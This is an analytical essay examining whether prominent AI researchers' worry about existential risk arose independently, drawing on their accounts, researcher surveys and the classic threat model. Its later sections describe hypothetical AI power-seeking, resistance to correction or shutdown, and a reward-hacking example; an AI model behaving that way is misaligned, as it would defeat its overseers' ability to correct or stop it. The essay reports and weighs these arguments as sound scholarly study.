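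His mind changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first he looked for its failures, and its incoherent answers suggested that it was still far from reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, and when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 he also saw clear progress in reasoning. He believed that the basic design had probably not changed and that the improvement came from more computing power and more or better training. If so, further progress might not require a new idea.

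Bengio also had evidence from his own unfinished research. For more than two years he had been working on a way to give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, and he thought it might succeed. ChatGPT seemed to have brought superhuman AI much closer, and his project might supply what was still missing. He cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, as he explains in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another essay from the summer of 2023. This evidence is the most independent part of his story, because he could not have learned from a donor or a book about AI risk how promising his research was. It is also hard for anyone else to check, and researchers can be too hopeful about their own projects.

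In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. By his account, after his views had begun to shift, he read more about AI safety to find out how worried to be, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. The order matters for the funding criticism because the literature had been available to him for years, while donors were paying for more of it, but he changed course only after seeing a system that surprised him.

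Its influence is plain in the FAQ, where Bengio cites "the AI safety literature" when explaining that self-preservation may emerge as a useful step towards almost any goal. He also borrows Russell's example of gorillas, which humans are driving towards extinction without meaning to. Russell gave him feedback on the draft, as did Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In the August essay, Bengio thanks 15 people, including the safety researchers Sören Mindermann and David Krueger.

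These acknowledgements date from after Bengio's public warning, and the draft readers he thanks may not be the people who changed his mind. They do show that by the summer he was discussing his case with specialists in the field, so agreement between his later essays and theirs is weaker evidence of independence than his reaction to ChatGPT. The 22 readers listed in the FAQ also include people from outside that field, such as Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs.

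There are signs that he was checking the argument and not only repeating it. He wrote the FAQ as a debate with a sceptic, said he would like to be convinced that there was no need to worry, and admitted to having once held some of the sceptic's views. He also broke the danger into four events and asked experts to put a probability on each:

- A: within 10 years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
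- B: given A, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned by accident.
- D: existing defences prevent the catastrophe even so.

His formula for the overall risk is A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D). The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If each of the four had a probability of 50%, for example, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. The formula lets a critic reject one step without rejecting the whole, though it does not make anyone's guesses more accurate.

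### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton began to change his mind when he compared computers with brains. He had spent his career making AI more brain-like because he believed the brain was better. He told TIME that over February 2023 he had a "slow eureka moment" and realised that digital intelligence might already be better and only needed to be bigger.

Hinton gave several reasons in interviews that May. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, whereas the models behind ChatGPT had perhaps half a trillion to a trillion, according to Hamilton (2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). Yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so Hinton suspected that its learning algorithm was better than the brain's. Computers can also share what they learn faster than people can. If a thousand copies of a model are each trained on something different,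 all of them can have the results at once, while a person who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly to other people. Bengio, who credits Hinton's May lecture in Cambridge for this point, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second.

The comparison of connections is the weaker of the two reasons. A language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so it might store more knowledge without learning any better from each page. Researchers had long pointed out that neural networks need much more data than people do. Hinton replied that once trained, a model such as GPT-4 learns new tasks quickly. The point about sharing does not depend on this dispute, because identical copies of a program can run on many machines.

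Hinton used a different kind of argument for the second half of the concern, that AI systems with superior intelligence would seek control. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's fear that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems will find that control over the world helps with almost every other goal. They could gain that control by manipulating people, having read everything Machiavelli wrote. This is instrumental convergence, the third step in Russell's argument. Hinton did not get this idea from observing GPT-4, which had not tried to take over anything, and he did not say in these interviews where he got it.

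Turing made part of Hinton's case in 1951, when he pointed out that machines would not die and could learn from one another. Hinton may have worked this out for himself by thinking about hardware, but both men would be wrong if the advantages of digital machines matter less than they supposed.

Given his professional contacts, Hinton had probably met the argument about control before 2023. Ilya Sutskever, his former student and partner in a famous 2012 image-recognition success, became chief scientist at OpenAI, and Brownell writes that Sutskever has voiced views on AI risk consistent with those of effective altruists. Hinton was also a mentor to Bengio, who had read Russell. Even so, TIME quotes Bengio as saying that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That makes it unlikely that either copied the other in early 2023, although they knew each other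 and had shared a field, a set of methods and a Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

In 2026 Axios was still citing Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction. The reasons he gave in 2023 explain why he thinks AI will surpass people and might seek control, but they don't yield a probability of extinction. That requires a further judgment about how likely AI is to gain control and kill everyone.

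### What came from observation, reading and colleagues

| | Observing AI systems | Arguments read | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Names no system that convinced him by 2013; uses social media software as an example in 2019 | Cites Turing, Wiener and Good, and later Bostrom and Tegmark | Wrote with Tegmark, Wilczek and Hawking in 2014, after he was convinced |
| Bengio | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own research cut his forecast to 5–20 years | A preprint of Russell's 2019 book; more safety literature in 2023 | Credits Hinton's lecture; safety researchers commented on his drafts in 2023 |
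| Hinton | Language models persuaded him that digital intelligence may be better than the brain | Names none in the 2023 interviews, but his argument about control matches Russell's | Names none; had ties to Sutskever and Bengio |

What Bengio and Hinton observed mainly changed their view of how soon AI would overtake people. Their reasons for expecting such a system to escape control were largely theoretical, and Bengio had encountered them years earlier in Russell's book. Two leading experts on neural networks were startled by the same technology for partly different reasons, which gives an outsider good grounds to think it is advancing faster than experts expected. Their agreement that it would seize control is weaker evidence that it will, because they may both be relying on the same short argument.

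Even on timing, they were reacting to the same few language models. If those models were a misleading guide to how close AI was to human ability, both men could have made the same mistake. In Barnett's terms, one man's opinion might be predictable from the other's even if neither copied.

### What self-report can establish

Some parts of these histories are easy to confirm because Russell's 1995 textbook section, the 2014 article and the 2023 letter still exist. Bengio's praise for *Human Compatible* fits his statement that he took the argument seriously, although a reader who had seen only the endorsement might have assumed that the argument also changed his work. He had little to gain by admitting that he accepted an argument about human extinction and then carried on as before, and an invented conversion story would probably have been more flattering.

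It is harder to confirm why researchers became concerned than when, partly because people tend to explain a change of mind with the best reasons they have now. Hinton says he changed his mind in February 2023, but one of the main examples he gave in May was GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March. Similarly, Bengio lists Hinton's May lecture among the reasons for his concern, although Bengio had gone public two months earlier. Both men may be remembering correctly, and the later evidence may have strengthened their concern, but it cannot have started it.

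Nor can people observe what they would have believed in other circumstances. Bengio knows that the preprint did not change his course, but he cannot know whether ChatGPT would have frightened him if he had never read it. He might have seen only a very good chatbot. Donors could also have affected him indirectly, by paying for work that shaped the safety literature he turned to in 2023, without his ever noticing. His sincerity is no evidence against that, though it would be some evidence against a claim that he adopted the view for money. (Bengio himself warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.)

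Sutton read Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tegmark, lived through the same year of chatbots and was not persuaded. So reading the literature and seeing the technology do not always produce the concern, even in a pioneer of the field. But Russell, Bengio and Hinton are famous in this debate because they changed their minds, so their cases cannot show how often researchers do.

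## What surveys of AI researchers show

Judging the views of AI researchers by the famous ones who came to worry about existential risk can create a selection effect, because those researchers get attention partly for their views. A survey can reduce this distortion by choosing people for something other than their opinions, such as having published at a leading AI conference. Each person's answer then counts equally, regardless of their views or fame. Bengio was one of 2,778 researchers who took part in such a survey in 2023.

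Choosing people by their publications can introduce a milder selection effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Surveys also don't record where opinions came from, so a high figure could reflect thousands of separate judgments or one argument that thousands of people have heard.

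### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The survey Bengio answered was the third by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 15% responded. The invitation said the survey was about the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The team offered $50 for taking part.

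A random draw decided which of three questions about extinction each respondent received:

| Outcome whose probability respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

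A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or more. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

The second row is a reason not to take the exact figures too seriously. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is only one of those routes. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. People may find an outcome more plausible when the question names a cause. Wording made an even bigger difference to forecasts of timing. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

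The safer conclusion is only that most respondents did not dismiss the danger. Nearly all of them answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of those who answered, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, and 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

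The results also changed little while EA-linked donors were building up the field of AI safety. The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, a year after Open Philanthropy began funding the field, and it was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys, even though open letters calling for a pause and warning of extinction had appeared between them. If donors and publicity had been winning over researchers in general, these figures should have risen. This is evidence against the claim that funding spread concern through the whole profession, but funding could still have created a smaller, more worried group within it.

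Another explanation for the steady 5% is that people enter it for any danger they can't rule out. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk were nearly a million times lower when they first saw example odds for other rare events. Grace doubts that this explains the survey result, because a researcher who meant a tiny probability would more naturally have entered 0% or 1%. That is reasonable, but researchers who sincerely answer 5% may still be guessing.

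### Objections to the questions, the sample and the funder

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some, for example, had respondents assume that somebody would eventually build machines that outperform people at everything. The complaint is fair for the question on long-run effects, but the three questions in the table did not include that assumption, and their medians were just as high.

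Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This is a problem for the argument that researchers have independently reached the same conclusion, since two who both answer 5% may have different events in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and Grace warns that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The survey also asked how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Respondents rated taking actions to attain power as the least likely, although much of the argument that humans could lose control of AI depends on that trait.

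Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored an invitation and suspected that other busy, senior people had too. She was right that senior people were less likely to respond. In the organisers' samples of respondents and non-respondents, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and those in industry were 61% as likely. This may not have changed the result, since academics and people in industry gave the same median of 5%.

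Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues thank MacAskill, Tallinn and Tegmark, among many others, for their help. In response to the charge of bias, Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it went to respondents to attract people with no interest in the subject. She also told Scientific American that AI Impacts staff hold varied views and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction from AI. These replies make it unlikely that anyone distorted the answers, but they don't address the funder's influence over which questions researchers answer, which is closer to Gebru's complaint about the research agenda.

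Since 85% of invited researchers did not respond, the most obvious worry is that those concerned about AI risk were more likely to take part. Grace's best evidence against this is the answers of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no cause to promote, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about one respondent in ten called the subject a particular interest.

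This defence also weakens the survey as evidence of the danger, because someone who can barely remember thinking about a danger is a poor judge of it. Such a person might well have entered 5% whether or not the danger was real. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried. So the survey is good evidence that ordinary AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but much weaker evidence that they have examined it.

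Roughly 1,560 published researchers in the survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if none of the 85% who did not respond would have done the same, that is many times the number of scientists whom defenders of the convergence argument usually name.

### Severin Field's survey

If researchers form their concern independently of the AI safety field, many of them should hold it without knowing that field's literature. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field measured both researchers' concern and their familiarity with the literature. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, but Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and participants in the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge programme on AI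 safety. Field was an ERA fellow, and the fellowship paid for the study.

Respondents rated nine statements. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than people claim, but this means the 77% measures mild concern. The statement is also about catastrophe, which covers much more than extinction.

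Other answers were more evenly divided:

- 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.
- 42% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, too far away to be worth worrying about.
- 37% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own.
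- 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

Field found that these answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it would have no goals, that an off switch would be enough and that warnings were overblown. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to protect itself and thought researchers should worry. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner.

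Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Russell's and Hinton's arguments about control. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. That last figure was 33% for the AI alignment problem and 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

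### Does the literature produce the concern?

These results can be read as support for the convergence argument. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of respondents both thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and hardly knew what instrumental convergence was. Their concern can't have come from studying the safety literature closely.

Researchers who do not know the term could still have encountered the idea. Anyone who has read an interview with Hinton, or seen a film in which a computer refuses to be switched off, has met a version of the argument. So although unfamiliarity with the term is good evidence that a researcher is not a specialist, it is poor evidence that they thought of the danger independently.

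Field's preferred explanation is that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Only 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from Field's fellowship. They were far more worried than the others and knew the safety terms better, so this small group could account for much of the weak correlation.

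The direction of causation is also uncertain. Researchers who already find AI risk plausible have more reason to read about it, so their views may have led them to the reading rather than the other way round.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. One was Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, another was a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a third was an ordinary news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and it was similar across passages. Only 87 people reached this stage, so each passage had about 20 readers. The experiment could have detected a large change in opinion from reading one excerpt, but years of reading and conversation might still change views when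 a single excerpt does not.

Both readings are probably partly right. Mild concern is common among researchers who don't know the specialist literature, while strong concern is more common among those who do, whether the concern or the reading came first. The convergence argument is therefore stronger as a case that researchers outside the field take the danger seriously than as a case that they independently share the field's level of alarm.

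Field's sample is too small and too dependent on personal contacts to settle much more than this. Recruitment can change such figures greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a question almost identical to the one AI Impacts used.

### Surveys from outside the safety field

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey by academics at University College London who think AI safety puts too much emphasis on speculative, long-term risks. If their views affected the results, the bias should run the opposite way from any at AI Impacts. They object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as prophets and leaves no room for other concerns. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had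 written AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. The one open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Existential risk was mentioned in 3.4% of the 3,718 answers. Malicious use was mentioned most often (10.6%), followed by other misuse, misinformation and job loss. On a separate question, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

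The 3.4% does not contradict the earlier median of 5%. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed. Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers think extinction is possible but few consider it their main worry.

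The team's categories make concern about existential risk look rarer than it was, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together, the three categories come to at most 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation. The total may be lower because one answer could fall under several categories. Karanam, who reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* having read and coded most of the answers, thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into more mainstream use. The share of respondents who named existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

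The London survey also had a lower response rate. Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the responses the team analysed, while the team's own figure of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The team did not pay participants and asked questions only in English. In both surveys, the people who did not respond may hold different views.

About half of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. In Field's survey, respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about also tended to give other sceptical answers. Some of the disagreement about extinction may therefore be about whether AGI will arrive.

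O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other recent surveys. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The Pew Research Center found that the 1,013 experts it surveyed, like the public, wanted more regulation. These results show that concern about AI is common among experts, but none of them is an estimate of the chance of extinction, so they can't confirm or refute the AI Impacts figure.

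In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, but the concerns they raised most often were concentrated power and progress accelerating out of public view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The interviewers are not outsiders to AI safety (David Krueger is one of the safety researchers Bengio thanked in 2023), and 25 interviews are too few to represent the profession.

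The two largest surveys are already old for such a fast-moving subject. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the FAQ.

### Researchers in China

There appears to be no survey of Chinese AI researchers alone, although the convergence argument relies heavily on Chinese scientists. The closest substitute is a comparison within the AI Impacts survey. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who took it in Europe or North America gave 5%. The Asian group was also slightly less likely to respond, so a representative sample might have shown a little more concern. This is some evidence against the view that the fear is a product of Californian and British philanthropy. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many of these researchers may have since studied or worked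 in the West.

About 300 respondents to the London survey worked in China (8% of those who gave a country), but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report their answers separately. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. The students worried most about surveillance and misinformation, followed by existential risk. They were not AI researchers, and people can be optimistic about AI and still have some concern about extinction, as most of the AI Impacts respondents did.

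### A poll of language models

Many matching answers can also come from a few sources. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first AI Impacts question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the model named loss of control as the most likely cause.

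Kauk does not treat the language models' answers as independent judgments. The models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. Asking more models therefore adds little evidence, just as counting more of the guru's followers adds little in Goldman's example.

The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. This spread shows that the researchers are not all repeating one number, but it doesn't show that they relied on separate evidence.

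## Agreement on the conclusion and agreement on how catastrophe would happen

Hinton and Bengio both warn of catastrophe, but they may have different disasters in mind. The disasters they expect can show how much the field funded by EA-linked donors has influenced their views. A threat model is a specific, step-by-step account of how a catastrophe would happen. The literature on AI existential risk has a classic threat model, and an outsider could endorse all of it or only its conclusion that AI is dangerous.

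### The classic threat model

The model has four steps:

1. Someone builds an AI system that is better than people at planning and acting.
2. Its goal differs from what its makers intended.
3. It seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. People try to correct it or switch it off, and fail because it has reason to stop them.

Russell's 2019 argument follows the same steps, but others had worked them out before him. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces the discussion since 2000 to Yudkowsky's informal writings, which Bostrom later made systematic. Much of the third step comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

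Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Like Russell's coffee robot, it would resist being switched off, and it would try to get more computing power and energy regardless of whom it hurt.

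Omohundro took the claim about "any design" from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round in circles and waste money. An AI able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value. It would then protect that measure from change, as a book lover would refuse a treatment that created a desire to burn books.

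Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting grains of sand. The second thesis, instrumental convergence, underlies the third step. Bostrom's examples of useful means include survival and keeping one's present goals. A machine given new goals would no longer work towards its old ones, so it might resist correction even if nobody tried to switch it off.

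Yudkowsky once presented the model to the economist Bryan Caplan as a list of statements and asked which he denied. In the version Caplan (2016) quotes, an AI built to make paperclips "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge.

The three originators had links to one another. Bostrom credits Omohundro and quotes Yudkowsky, and Omohundro's talk credits comments from Carl Shulman, who also worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues. But they had published all the main parts of the model by 2012, three years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, so its money paid for people to study and develop an existing model.

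Each step is open to challenge. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the argument by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, supports the second step with examples from real systems. Developers rewarded one AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These are small failures, and neither system sought power. The overview also reports an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that training and human intentions will limit which goals future systems have, so a thesis about most possible goals may not apply to them. Eric Drexler, another researcher, argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of its own. Someone who accepts either objection can still think AI is dangerous for other reasons.

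### What four researchers say would happen

Joint statements are poor evidence of what each signatory expects. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Hinton and Bengio signed, ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not describe how AI would cause it, so people with incompatible views of how it would happen can sign it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also co-wrote the 2023 paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, but the views they share in it may be the result of negotiation.

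The table therefore compares what each of them has said separately. It adds Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of neural networks, whose entries come mainly from his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. Bengio's quotations are from his FAQ. Hinton's are from his May 2023 talk, as Brown reports it, and from two December 2024 texts, the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) and the Nobel *Banquet speech* (Hinton, 2024). Russell's column summarises *Human Compatible*.

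| | Hinton | Bengio | Russell | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI more intelligent than people: "We have no idea whether we can stay in control" | Superhuman AI whose handlers have "something like dynamite in their hands" | A fixed objective that leaves out things people care about | Unreliable AI with wide access: "the critical variable is not intelligence but power" |
| Misuse | The short-term danger: "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it" | One of two routes; it takes only "a few of them with violent or misguided intentions" | A separate problem that the main argument does not need | Central: "what criminals, including terrorists, might do" |
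| The system's own goals | More control is "a very good subgoal" | An AI could develop "subgoals of its own" | Almost any objective is a reason to avoid being switched off | "I am not worried, immediately, about 'AGI risk'" |
| Speed | An even chance of smarter-than-human AI in "between four and 19 years" | 5 to 20 years; "If it is too quick, the danger of mishaps increases greatly" | An intelligence explosion is possible but might peter out | Rapid self-improvement is not "an immediate possibility" |
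| Remedy | "I wish I had a nice, simple solution" | Put the most powerful AI "in the hands of international organizations" | Machines that are unsure what people want and so defer to them | A "global, neutral, non-profit" agency |

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all accept the third step of the classic model, while Marcus does not rely on it. Bengio had read Russell, so the two did not reach it independently. It is unclear where Hinton got it. He mentioned Turing in the Nobel interview, but Turing's warnings did not include this step.

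Hinton's and Bengio's accounts both differ somewhat from the classic model. Bostrom warned against expecting an artificial mind to resemble a human one, but in 2024 Hinton expected AI systems to "be like us", compared training them to raising a child, and objected to letting them learn from the diaries of serial killers. A machine that behaves badly because it imitates bad people is a different danger from one that pursues a badly chosen goal. Hinton's view has since shifted, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was talking about "alien beings".

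Misuse plays a larger part in Hinton's and Bengio's accounts than in the classic model, which doesn't require a bad actor. When Hinton left Google, his "nightmare scenario" was that someone like Vladimir Putin would give robots the ability to create subgoals, and that the robots would conclude they needed more power (Fortune, 2023). By September 2026 he was warning that, even without a bad actor, AI might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but the main concern he gave was people exploiting chatbots for cyberattacks, disinformation and attacks on democracy (O'Brien, 2023, *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). His FAQ also counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, even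 if most people survive.

The researchers' proposed remedies have converged more than their threat models. Bengio and Marcus both proposed international bodies in 2023. By October 2026, Constantin reports, Hinton had joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI. He also wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before release, as drug companies must (Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). People propose inspections and international agencies for many dangerous technologies, so these ideas do not depend on the classic model. Russell's remedy does depend on it, because it replaces the fixed objective in the second step with uncertainty about what people want, which gives the machine a reason to accept correction.

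### Marcus and Hinton

Marcus and Hinton were both deeply worried about AI, despite having argued for years about how it works. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, written just after Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote that Hinton had "converged on his own" to a very similar position. He summed up their quarrel over explicit symbols and rules as "I love symbols; he hates them." Hinton also thinks neural networks understand the world, which Marcus disputes. Marcus considered large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence.

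Hinton and Marcus's agreement is more informative because they disagree about what neural networks can do. Hinton's alarm depends on language models being a step towards something more intelligent than people. Marcus worried because companies were connecting models he considered mediocre to other software and to millions of users. If either is wrong about what neural networks can do, the other's reasons for concern would still hold.

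They already knew something of each other's views, however. Marcus says he "independently" made Hinton's points in a TED talk less than two weeks before Hinton's resignation, but he had heard of Hinton's worries second-hand in March and had publicised them. The remedy is more plausibly independent, since Marcus says he first proposed an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 2017. Marcus is also the source for their agreement. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he says he tried to set their differences aside in the comments he sent to Hinton. After Hinton's reply, he concluded that they still differed on technical details but agreed that the risk was serious and that independent scientists should have a say.

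A bigger problem is that the catastrophe Marcus described might not be existential. He imagined that terrorists using language models might help cause a nuclear war or release a pathogen worse than Covid-19, killing many people but perhaps not everyone. In June 2023 he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Taipei Times, 2023). He and Hinton are therefore good evidence that people with opposed views of the technology can both find it dangerous, but they do not both confirm that it poses an existential risk.

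### Decisive and accumulative risk

Marcus's chain of smaller harms resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis about AI existential risk, though Marcus doubted that his own chain would end in extinction. On this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes it from the decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanently cripples humanity.

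Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices and power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. The scenario does not require an AI that seeks power. But a risk is existential only if people would never recover, and a sceptic could accept all these harms while doubting that they would be permanent.

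The accumulative hypothesis changes who counts as agreeing that AI is an existential risk. Kasirzadeh recalls that Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns, such as discrimination by AI systems, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If the hypothesis is right, some of the social harms that Hinton set apart from existential risk could contribute to it. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could sincerely call AI an existential risk and still think that protecting elections and jobs matters more than research on controlling superintelligence.

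The two hypotheses can overlap. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* describes AI systems that plot to gain influence, but also competition that pushes companies, governments and armies to hand decisions to AI until it fills critical roles. Hinton, Bengio and Russell co-wrote the paper, so they have warned of a gradual route to catastrophe as well as a sudden one.

### The dilemma about detail

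Outside researchers who hold the detailed classic model of how catastrophe would happen probably learned it from the same literature as effective altruists did, which would weaken the convergence argument. Those who share only the broad conclusion may well have reached it independently, but their agreement gives little support to the model.

Agreement on how catastrophe would happen is stronger evidence of a shared source than agreement that it could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI researchers have encountered the classic literature, and that 60% of those who have and 5% of those who have not describe power-seeking as a means to other goals. A researcher who gives this account is then 12 times as likely to have encountered the literature as not, so the probability of exposure rises from 50% to 92%. Suppose also that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second say that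 AI could be catastrophic. Knowing only that a researcher says this raises the probability of exposure from 50% to 67%.

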